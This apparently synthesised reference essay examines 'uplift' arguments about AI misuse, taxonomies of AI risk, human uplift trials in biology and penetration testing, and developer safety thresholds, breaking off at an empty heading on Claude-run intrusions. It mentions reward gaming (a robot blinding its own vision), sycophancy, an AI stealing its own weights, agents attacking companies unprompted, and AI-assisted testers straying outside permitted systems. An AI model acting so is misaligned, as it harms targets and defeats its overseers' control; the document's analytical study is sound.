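# Autonomous AI agents as attackers and the assumption of a human attacker

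## What an uplift argument says and what it assumes about the attacker

Autonomous AI attackers are AI systems that carry out an attack, usually on a computer network, with little or no direction from a person. Until about 2025 they were mostly a subject for speculation, and people who worried about AI misuse pictured a human criminal, spy or terrorist who could do more damage with an AI system's help. That extra damage, or the extra chance of causing it, is usually called uplift. Since then, AI systems have done most of the work in some real break-ins, and in July 2026 some AI systems attacked a company without any person telling them to. An argument about uplift to human attackers fits such cases badly. How badly depends on what the argument assumes, which the people who use it seldom state.

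### Agents and intrusions

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a programmer puts it in a loop with tools. The model writes out an action, such as a command to run or a page to open, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks the next action. If someone asks why a website is slow, a chatbot can only list likely causes, while an agent can open the server's logs, test one guess after another and change a setting. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of advice from the cybersecurity agencies of five governments, describes agents as systems that can "take actions on their own". Whoever sets up an agent decides how much it can do without a person. Many agents stop at approval points, where a person has to give permission before the work continues, and the same agent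 can run with dozens of these or none.

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system, together with what leads up to it and what follows. Security specialists divide it into stages. The best-known scheme, the Cyber Kill Chain of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, has seven. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes them. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares malicious software to suit it (weaponisation) and gets that software to the target, often by email (delivery). The software uses a flaw in the system (exploitation), gains lasting access (installation) and opens a channel back to the attacker (command and control), who then does whatever the attack was for, such as stealing files or shutting something down (actions on objectives).

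MITRE ATT&CK, a more detailed catalogue, lists fourteen kinds of step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) notes that real attackers skip some of these steps, repeat others and take them out of the listed order. Still, failing at one essential step usually ends an attack.

### The argument

Stripped down, the uplift argument has three premises and a conclusion:

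1. Some people want to cause grave harm.
2. Most of them lack the skill or the time to do it.
3. An AI system can supply part of what they lack, beyond what they could already get elsewhere.
4. So once the AI system is available, more attacks succeed.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the fullest statement of the argument. Amodei writes that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined character, and so has little reason to do it. He names two exceptions: the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. He fears that AI will "break the correlation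 between ability and motive" by giving the angry loner the ability of an expert. His main concern is biology, but he extends the argument to cyberattacks.

The argument also depends partly on novices far outnumbering experts. If the wish to do harm is about as rare in both groups, then nearly all the people who have it are novices.

Amodei also raises what he considers the best objection, that bad actors may never use a model even if it could help them. Many violent people are erratic and may lack the patience for a project that takes months, even with an AI guiding them. He replies that some terrorists do plan for years, as the September 11 hijackers did, and that a single biological attack could kill millions. This leaves an open dispute about how a very small number of people would behave. The objection is much weaker for computer crime, because many people already break into systems for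 money and would have an ordinary reason to accept an AI's help.

A different objection concerns the step from premise 3 to the conclusion. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, notes that serious harm tends to require a series of tasks and that a model may help with only a few of them. A person with perfect instructions for making a weapon still has to find materials and a place to work. Again, this objection is stronger in biology than in computing, where most of the steps take place on a computer.

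### Putting numbers on it

A simple formula makes the argument easier to inspect:

H = N × k × p × D

H is the expected harm in a year. N is the number of people willing to attack, k is the number of attempts each makes that year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a success. Murray and colleagues build their estimates from the same four factors.

Take some invented numbers. Two hundred people are willing to attack small companies. Each makes five attempts a year, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and a success costs the victim $2 million. That makes 1,000 attempts, 10 successes and $20 million of harm a year. Now an AI system comes out that raises p from 1% to 3% and changes nothing else. There are 30 successes and $60 million of harm. The uplift is $40 million, because the first $20 million would have happened anyway. (A tripling is not outlandish. Amodei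 reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 pointed to AI "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas relevant to biological weapons.)

The starting figure has to include every tool the attackers already have. Suppose that free software and online guides had brought p to 2.5% before the AI system appeared. The system still takes attackers to 3% with the same answers, but now it accounts for five extra successes and $10 million. This difference from what people could already do is the marginal risk. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia may look alarming in a test and add nothing to the danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, based their framework for judging models that anyone can download on marginal risk. When they applied it to the automated search for software flaws, they judged the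 marginal risk from the models of early 2024 to be low.

One can also express uplift as a ratio. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it, who can still use search engines and other common tools. The ratio is 3 in the first version of the example and 1.2 in the second. If the person could not have done the task at all without AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. The paper treats that result as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny.

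The baseline of "existing tools" needs a fixed date or a fixed list. If a developer compares each new model only with the models already on the market, it can dismiss every increase in p as marginal even when the total is large. Five releases that each raise p by 30% make it 3.7 times what it was. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope, especially for downloadable models, which nobody can recall.

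In the model of Murray and colleagues, an attacker must succeed at every step included, so p, the chance that the whole attack succeeds, is the chance of succeeding at the first step, times the chance of succeeding at the second given the first, and so on. With ten steps at 63% each, the attack succeeds about 1% of the time. If each step rises to a little over 70%, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. Small improvements across a long chain therefore raise p as much as a large improvement at one step, and a test that looks at single steps can miss them.

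The second is that the factors do not change separately. AI also brings in newcomers, who are less skilled than existing attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) assumes in its estimates for the most demanding kinds of intrusion that AI draws in less skilled people, most of whom fail. If 100 such newcomers join the attackers in the example, each making five attempts with a success rate of 0.5%, harm rises from $60 million to $65 million. But someone tracking only the average success rate would see it fall from 3% to about 2.2% and conclude that attackers were getting worse.

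Real estimates of this kind are not very good so far, so the formula is more useful for showing where people disagree. Murray and colleagues modelled nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and found that the AI of the time raised expected harm in seven of them, with no single factor responsible. But human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, and language models stood in for experts in the other eight. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

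### Why the argument appealed

The premises of an uplift argument don't require an AI system to want anything. Amodei opens his chapter on misuse by supposing that the problem of AI systems acting against human wishes is already solved, and the danger he describes remains. If anything, perfect obedience makes it worse, since the AI would then obey a murderer too. Kapoor and colleagues, who were far more sceptical about the size of the risk, set aside AI takeover scenarios in a footnote because their argument didn't need them. People who disagreed about nearly everything else in AI safety could argue about marginal risk in the same terms.

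The argument does not depend on general intelligence either. Amodei's version makes the strong assumption of a "genius in everyone's pocket", but premise 3 requires much less. A narrow program that did one hard step of an attack well would be enough to raise p.

An uplift argument is about a specific attacker, task and set of tools, so researchers can test it with a trial in which some people have the AI system and others do not. A regulator can ask for the result. Dubber and Lazar complain that accounts of AI escaping human control, by contrast, mostly show that a catastrophe is conceivable without explaining how it would happen. Companies and governments have therefore probably preferred uplift arguments.

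### What the attacker is supposed to bring

An uplift argument can assume little about the AI because it assumes a good deal about the human. The human-attacker assumption is the premise that a person is behind every attack. This reference divides it into four parts, which are not a standard scheme: a person forms the intent, supplies the skill, supplies the attention, and can be deterred or caught. Most writers on uplift would probably find these parts too obvious to list.

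Of the assumptions about the attacker, intent is the closest to the definition of misuse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute defines misuse risk as the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, and its guideline excludes accidents. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that the scholarly literature on AI and terrorism consistently treats AI as a tool. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes the assumption most explicit. It presents a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for an imaginary developer. The case includes the claim that the AI assistant can add to the risk only by helping novices, and it rests partly on the premise that the assistant "cannot cause large-scale harm autonomously". Stating this premise is useful because readers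 can check it against later systems.

Skill is less simple, because an uplift argument assumes that AI supplies some of it and the person supplies the rest. The ratio used by Vaccaro and colleagues divides the success rate of humans with AI by that of humans without it. They recommend that every trial also test the AI alone, to catch cases in which the person merely passes on what the model produced. Suppose a novice succeeds 1% of the time unaided and 3% with AI, and the AI alone also succeeds 3% of the time. The uplift ratio is 3, as if the novice had become three times as capable, even though the novice has added nothing to what the AI achieves alone.

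Attention means the hours a person spends on the attack, reading results, deciding what to try next and not giving up. Clymer and colleagues put it at the heart of their model. They define an attempt as more than two weeks' work by a novice with less than $30,000, and calculate the yearly risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts in a year (N × k in the simpler formula), D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how the time that attackers are willing to spend is spread among them. The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers. Uplift is then R with the AI assistant minus R without it. Safeguards enter the model as lost time: an attacker who has to spend days getting round a model's refusals has fewer days left for the attack, and more of them quit. That is a sensible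 way to model a person. It works only on an attacker whose hours run out.

The last part of the assumption is that others can deter or catch the attacker. The safeguards in the same safety case include identity checks, account bans and reports to the police, all of which presuppose an identifiable person with something to lose. Fear of punishment also lowers N and k before any safeguard is applied. Amodei's able but unwilling virologist is another example, since having a career and a reputation to lose is part of what keeps such people harmless.

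The four parts can fail separately, with different consequences. If AI supplies all the skill, the uplift argument gets stronger, because p goes up and almost anyone can be an attacker. If nobody has to pay attention, human attention no longer limits k, and one willing person can make as many attempts as they can afford to run. Deterrence could weaken while the other three hold, for instance if an attack left no trail back to the person who launched it. If no person intended the attack, N is zero, because N counts willing people, and the formula puts the expected harm at zero.

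## 2018 to 2025: how AI risks were divided into misuse, accident and structure

A formula that gives zero harm whenever nobody wants to attack leaves out unintended harm. People who wrote about uplift knew that AI systems could cause such harm, but they left it to others. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers on AI risk wrote separate agendas for accidents and for misuse. In 2019, two critics argued that both missed much of the danger.

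### Accidents and malicious use

Of the three categories, accident was defined first. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only roughly, and the finished system did something harmful and unexpected. The paper's test is to compare what happened with what the designer wanted, then look for the error. The objective function, which is the formal score that the system learns to maximise, may be wrong. The designer may know the right objective, but checking the system against it often may take too many resources. Or the objective may be fine, but the system learns badly because of poor data or reckless experiments.

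Their running example is an office cleaning robot. It knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster. If it is rewarded for an office free of messes, it may disable its own vision so that it finds none. It may also try using a wet mop on an electrical outlet. None of these failures involves an attacker, so catching attackers would not prevent them.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), whose 26 authors again included Amodei, considers only cases in which a person or organisation deploys AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. It leaves unintended harm to the AI safety literature. It also excludes mass unemployment, careless racing between AI developers, and conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons react too fast, though it calls such dangers real and urgent. By 2018 there were therefore two clearly defined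 research agendas, and several acknowledged problems that belonged to neither.

### What automation would do for attackers

The 2018 report included a human attacker in its definition, but it also discussed at length the work that human would no longer need to do. Attackers usually have to choose between many crude attacks and a few good ones. Ordinary phishing sends the same deceptive message to everybody and is profitable only because it reaches so many people. Spear phishing tailors the message to one victim, which works better but takes skilled labour, since someone has to pick the target, study the target's friends and colleagues, and write something plausible. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to ease this trade-off by doing the research and the writing.

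In a made-up example, a criminal can either send 100,000 generic messages that fool one person in 10,000, or write 50 tailored ones that fool one in ten. The generic messages yield ten victims and the tailored ones yield five. If software could tailor all 100,000 messages equally well, there would be 10,000 victims. In terms of the uplift formula, the attacker would no longer have to accept a lower k to get a higher p.

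There was already some evidence for this. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a fully automated system that wrote tweets to suit each target's interests, and many of the targets clicked the link in the tweets. The report also raised the possibility that what an automated attacker learned from its many targets would outweigh the lack of skilled human attention to each one.

Brundage and colleagues also predicted that distance from the victim would make attacks harder to trace and make people more willing to attack, because they would feel less empathy and expect less trauma. Someone who sends an autonomous weapon to kill a person does not have to be there or look at the victim. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets, often develop post-traumatic stress. This is decent evidence about killing, but it is probably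 less relevant to computer crime, where attackers already rarely saw their victims.

One of the report's fictional scenarios is about the difficulty of tracing an attacker. A cleaning robot with a hidden bomb follows a ministry's own robots into the building and kills the finance minister. The police trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam but no further, because the buyer paid cash.

The 2018 report had already cast doubt on three of the four things that the human-attacker assumption expects from a person: skill, attention and the risk of getting caught. It could not question the fourth, intent, because it defined misuse by intent. This was all a forecast at the time. The authors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, and the winning program in a 2016 US government contest for automated hacking had done poorly against human experts.

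### Structure

By early 2019, AI risks were usually divided into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that people using these categories tend to look only at "the last step in a causal chain", meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on the same step, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on dangerous technology and punishment for culprits.

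Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash fits the definition of an accident, but hiring better engineers would not have removed that pressure.

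Zwetsloot and Dafoe separate the three perspectives by asking what would have to change to reduce the risk. For misuse, it is the motives, incentives or access of a malicious person. For an accident, it is the patience, competence or caution of an engineer. A risk is structural if changing any one agent's behaviour would leave it about where it was. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than who set it off. On one reading of the First World War, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped to bring about a war that few wanted. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. (Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.)

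The structural test is harder to apply than the other two because the answer depends on which agent one imagines changing. The pressure would remain if one Uber engineer were replaced with another, but perhaps not if the chief executive were replaced.

Partly for this reason, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a third category. On this view, the Uber crash is partly an accident and partly structural, and it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. A comment below the post reduces the scheme to three things that can go wrong, often all three together: malice, incompetence and incentives.

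Negligent harm was harder to classify. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post from January 2023, placed negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied there that the labels also assign blame. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashes, people call it an accident and blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or firm was at fault.

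Another comment under the Whittlestone post lists the finer scale that lawyers use: intent, oblique intent (the person knew the side effect would occur), recklessness (the person knew there was a chance of harm), negligence (the person should have known there was a chance of harm) and pure accident (nobody could have been expected to foresee the harm). If the only categories are "misuse" and "accident", each of the three middle grades has to be classified as one or the other.

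### Later sorting rules

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, tried to leave no gaps. They start from any harm on the scale of a whole society and ask up to five yes-or-no questions about whoever created the technology:

1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is mainly accountable for creating it? If not, the type is diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the impact was bigger than expected.
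3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it was worse than expected.
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, it was wilful indifference.
5. Were they mainly state actors? If not, it was criminal weaponisation, and if so, state weaponisation.

The wilful indifference type covers companies that foresee harm and carry on anyway, a case for which the older division had no category. The diffusion type covers cases like the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many firms interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes.

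The tree is better suited to deciding what a developer should answer for than to describing an attacker, because every question concerns the creators. A thief who uses an ordinary company's chatbot did not create it, and the company did not intend harm, so under a strict reading of the tree the theft belongs to one of the earlier types. Yet Critch and Russell's description of criminal weaponisation includes delivery drones that someone converts to carry explosives.

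Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, instead collected other people's lists of risks. Their database, which they maintain at MIT and elsewhere, held 1,725 risks from 74 documents by March 2026. One of its two classifications sorts risks by cause, according to whether a human or an AI system made the decision or took the action, whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Each of these three distinctions also has an "other" category.

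The division of AI risks into misuse, accident and structure developed from a table in Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), which classified AI systems by whether they became dangerous on purpose, by mistake, through their environment or independently. Yampolskiy worried most about systems made dangerous on purpose, because a malicious designer can build in every other kind of fault.

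The MIT definition of intent refers only to a goal and an expected outcome, so it does not require a person. An analyst can therefore code a risk as both intentional and caused by an AI system, a combination that has no name when risks are divided only into misuse and accident. Slattery and colleagues attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and classed 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. These figures reflect how people have described risks, not how often harm happens. The team also concedes that choosing between human and AI is a simplification, because many risks come from the two interacting.

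The most detailed rules came from Google DeepMind. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, whose first author is the same Rohin Shah, name four areas:

- Misuse: a user intentionally uses the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the AI system causes harm through a fairly short series of outputs, without knowing that it would, and the user did not ask for the harm.
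- Structural risks: no human or AI intends the harm, and its cause stretches over so long a time that people could in principle counteract it.

The distinction depends on the word "knowingly", which the team uses very broadly. An AI system "knows" the reason an output is harmful if that reason is present in the system or its training, so that it could in principle predict the reason, even if it can't put it into words. If a chatbot jokes about death and nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral, the joke is a mistake, because the reason it is harmful lies outside the system. A model that turns down loan applicants because of their ethnicity is misaligned, because the bias is inside the model. This definition splits the older category of accident in two. The cleaning robot that blinds itself to earn its reward would now count as misaligned, while a robot that mops an outlet because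 it has no information about electricity has made a mistake.

Shah and colleagues grouped risks by the remedies they require. A developer can restrict a bad user's access and watch for abuse. If the system itself is misaligned, the developer can improve its training and also treat it like an untrusted employee. Ordinary testing deals with most mistakes, and structural risks need new norms or institutions. The team acknowledges that these areas overlap and leave gaps. In their example, a misaligned AI system recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They suggest using the defences against both misuse and misalignment in that case.

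The condition about time is less convincing. The 2010 flash crash took minutes, so under this condition it is not a structural risk unless one counts the years in which firms built up their trading programs. But the crash passes a second test in the same paper, similar to the one from 2019, because changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would not have prevented it.

Official assessments kept three headings. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that many governments support, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), keeps these headings but warns that a risk may fall under more than one. "Systemic" there means that the harm comes from widespread use of AI across society. The term is close to "structural" but puts less emphasis on incentives.

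### Four ordinary cases

These schemes were useful for classifying chatbot harms, and they mostly agreed. Using AI to imitate a relative's voice in a scam call is misuse. A Google system made a mistake in 2024 when it treated a sarcastic remark as serious advice and suggested glue to make cheese stick to pizza. A model that praises an argument because the user has said they like it is mildly misaligned, probably because human raters rewarded agreement. The problem is structural when machines write so much of the available text that readers no longer know what to trust, because no single writer or company could fix that by cutting back on machine-written text.

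These cases are easy to sort because the AI system produces only words or sounds, and a person then decides what to do with them. The swindler has to choose a victim and collect the money, and somebody has to put the glue on the pizza. Asking what that person wanted shows whether the harm was intended, and therefore whether to close the swindler's account or correct the model. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 that systems that only make recommendations have relatively little potential to cause harm, while a machine that controls an industrial process can do damage that people may be unable to correct or even oversee. An agent that runs its own commands is in the second category.

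## 2023 to 2025: help to a human attacker becomes the measure of danger

The chatbots of 2023 mostly produced text, so the danger from them depended largely on what a reader could do with it. Testers had already got models to share information about making biological weapons, but it was unclear whether that mattered, since plenty of the same information is on the internet. The obvious way to find out was to run an experiment like a drug trial.

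In the standard trial, researchers randomly assign people to two groups. Both groups get the same tasks and can use the internet, but only one gets the AI model. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI probably differ from people who don't. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so these trials use substitutes, such as a written plan or a harmless virus.

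### Two studies from January 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Participants answered five written questions, one for each stage of a biological attack from the idea to the release. The experts who got GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

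On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with 100 participants the trial could have detected only very large effects. OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift" and said it did not know how large an increase would be worrying. It tried using a score of 8 as the threshold for concern. On almost every question, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but these differences were not significant either.

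*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, used red teams, groups of people who play the attacker. Fifteen small teams had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours per person, to plan a biological attack. Some had only the internet, and others had a language model as well. Experts rated how workable each plan was on a nine-point scale. According to AI CERTs, a company that certifies AI skills, plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a p-value of 0.64. This means that if the models made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance in about 64 of 100 such studies.

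RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. But there were so few teams that the results depended a lot on who was in each one, a limitation that Mouton and colleagues acknowledged and the forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* also pointed out. A team that specialised in getting round a model's refusals produced the best plan.

Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both studies might have overstated their reassuring results. The RAND teams had only written plans, and OpenAI's participants had only looked up information. A model that adds little to a plan might still help someone in a lab work out why their cells keep dying.

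### From written answers to the laboratory

Developers continued to run their own trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one from 2024 in which Anthropic found no significant uplift among 30 experts using Claude 3. A year later, the company measured an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write that such results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 in a stricter safety class. They also criticize earlier trials for sometimes having only eight to ten participants, very few for such a decision.

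The largest trial in a real laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 sessions of four hours each. Their tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that makes cells glow green. Participants had to work out a method without instruction and pick the right materials from a list that also contained useless ones. Half of them could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

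Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling a flask is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

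The lack of a significant difference is good evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through almost every stage of the procedures.

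Zhang and colleagues got a very different result in a study done entirely on computers. Their 57 novices answered hard biology questions and did programming tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. AI raised their adjusted accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%. This is a large effect, about three and a half times, though the headline figure is 4.16 because it is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests with expert scores.

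But on most of these tests, the models did better still on their own. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. Novices with AI did better on some tests, including the very broad Humanity's Last Exam, where they scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. OpenAI had recruited people in 2024 partly because it thought a person would get better answers out of a model by rewording questions and correcting mistakes.

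### A trial in computer security

Nearly all the early trials were about biology. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one on penetration testing, in which people attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They paired 40 testers by experience and gave one member of each pair an AI agent. Each tester then had eight hours to attack an identical practice network. Only the outer part of the network could be reached from the internet, so testers had to break in before they could reach the internal machines.

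Testers with the agent scored 65.95 points on average, and those without it 26.75. The assisted tester won in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 assisted testers found weaknesses on the internal machines, compared with three of the 20 unassisted ones. (The best score of all, 158, went to someone working without AI, so skill still counted for a lot.)

Yu and colleagues also let the same agent attack the network alone. It scored 76, more than the average assisted tester. It found many weaknesses in the outer part of the network but never got a foothold on an internal machine. Whether the human testers added anything therefore depends on whether one counts weaknesses or looks at how far the attacker got.

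### How developers worded their thresholds

While researchers were running trials, developers wrote uplift into their safety policies. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will require stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy. They include Anthropic, with its Responsible Scaling Policy, Meta, with its Frontier AI Framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind changed its thresholds between the *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) and the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now in force.

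The table separates clauses about helping a person from clauses about a system that does the work itself. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Policy and field | Helping a person | Doing the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025, biology and chemistry | Helps novices create a known threat (High) or experts develop a dangerous new one (Critical) | Completes the making of a threat without human intervention, given the equipment (Critical) |
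| OpenAI, 2025, cyber | No separate clause | Automates whole operations against reasonably defended targets (High) or attacks hardened ones (Critical) |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025, cyber | Makes high-impact attacks far cheaper | Fully automates opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026, cyber | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | No separate clause |
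| Google DeepMind, April 2026, CBRN | Gives uplift to people with low to medium resources | No separate clause |
| Anthropic, 2025, CBRN | Helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon | No separate clause |
| Meta, 2025, cyber and biology | Gives less skilled people access to known weapons | Breaks into a well-defended company network from start to finish |

A human uplift trial can produce evidence for the middle column. To get evidence for the right-hand column, a developer has to have an agent attack a target without human help and see how far it gets.

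Biology thresholds mostly concern the people a model might help, which makes sense if a person has to do the laboratory work. OpenAI's cyber thresholds concern automation at both levels. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the exact wording of the Critical threshold, which a model can meet in either of two ways. It can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in many hardened systems "without human intervention". Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal", which is all a person would have to supply.

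OpenAI's models reached these levels over about fourteen months. ChatGPT Agent was rated High for biology in July 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cyber, and on September 1 it announced that a model called Astra had reached Critical. In that announcement, OpenAI said severe harm could come from a malicious user or from a model that takes harmful actions without authorisation when no malicious user is involved. Measurements of how much a model helps a person would not cover the second case.

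Google DeepMind changed its wording in the opposite direction. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) had a separate category for autonomy. The company removed that category in 2025, and by April 2026 it had also removed the cyber threshold for automated attacks, leaving only the one for uplift. It now defines misuse as threat actors using a model to cause harm. One can read that definition as covering full automation, since a criminal whose agent does everything has received a great deal of help, but it still requires a criminal. The 2026 policy deals with models that act against their developer's wishes under the heading of misalignment, where the relevant level concerns whether a model could seriously undermine human control.

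OpenAI also tracked "model autonomy" as one of four main categories in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of 2023. By April 2025 it had moved long-range autonomy to a list of areas that still needed research, as its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. So two leading developers gave autonomy a less prominent place in their policies just as agents were becoming more capable. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

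### What the trials leave out

An uplift trial holds the person fixed and measures how much better that person does with AI. In the security trial, the average score with AI was about 2.5 times the average without it. Vaccaro and colleagues warned that such a ratio can hide how little the person contributed. Yu and colleagues also ran the agent alone, which helps address this problem.

Even with such a run, the trial could register a change in the chance of success but not in the number of attempts, because each person attacked one network for eight hours. Suppose the agent could repeat its score of 76 on any similar network. Someone who started 100 copies against 100 networks would collect 7,600 points in those eight hours, about 280 times what the average unaided tester scored on one. The cost of computing would limit the number of copies, and a trial that gives each participant one network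 does not measure that limit.

If no person launched the attack, there is nobody to assign to either group. A researcher could still measure what the agent did, but the result would not be uplift as the thresholds use the term, because there would be no human attacker's earlier performance to compare it with.

Defenders of these trials can reply that the trials measure the realistic case wherever people still have to act. The laboratory trial strongly supports this argument. Anyone looking only at the models' scores on biology questions would have expected novices to gain a lot. Hong and colleagues report that specialists and practised forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, about five times the share that did. Unless automated laboratories take over the handling of cells and reagents, a test that leaves people out will probably overstate the danger in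 biology.

The reply is weaker for computer attacks. The agent never reached the internal machines alone, while most testers who worked with it did. But that result comes from a single configuration with an eight-hour limit, and Yu and colleagues had chosen the model partly because it seldom refused security work. Nearly half of the testers' 1,131 interventions steered the agent towards a next step, which an attacker might also have to do, but more than a fifth restricted or stopped it, often because a penetration tester has to stay within the systems that the client has agreed to.

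The assisted testers strayed outside the permitted systems 505 times and the unassisted ones 8 times. This is a serious fault in a professional test, but it would matter little to a criminal, who has not agreed to any limits. In a survey by Yu and colleagues, 85% of 167 people with experience of penetration testing said they would keep humans involved even if AI could do all the technical work. Their most common reason was to control risk and keep the testing within safe limits.

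## August to November 2025: intrusions run largely by Claude

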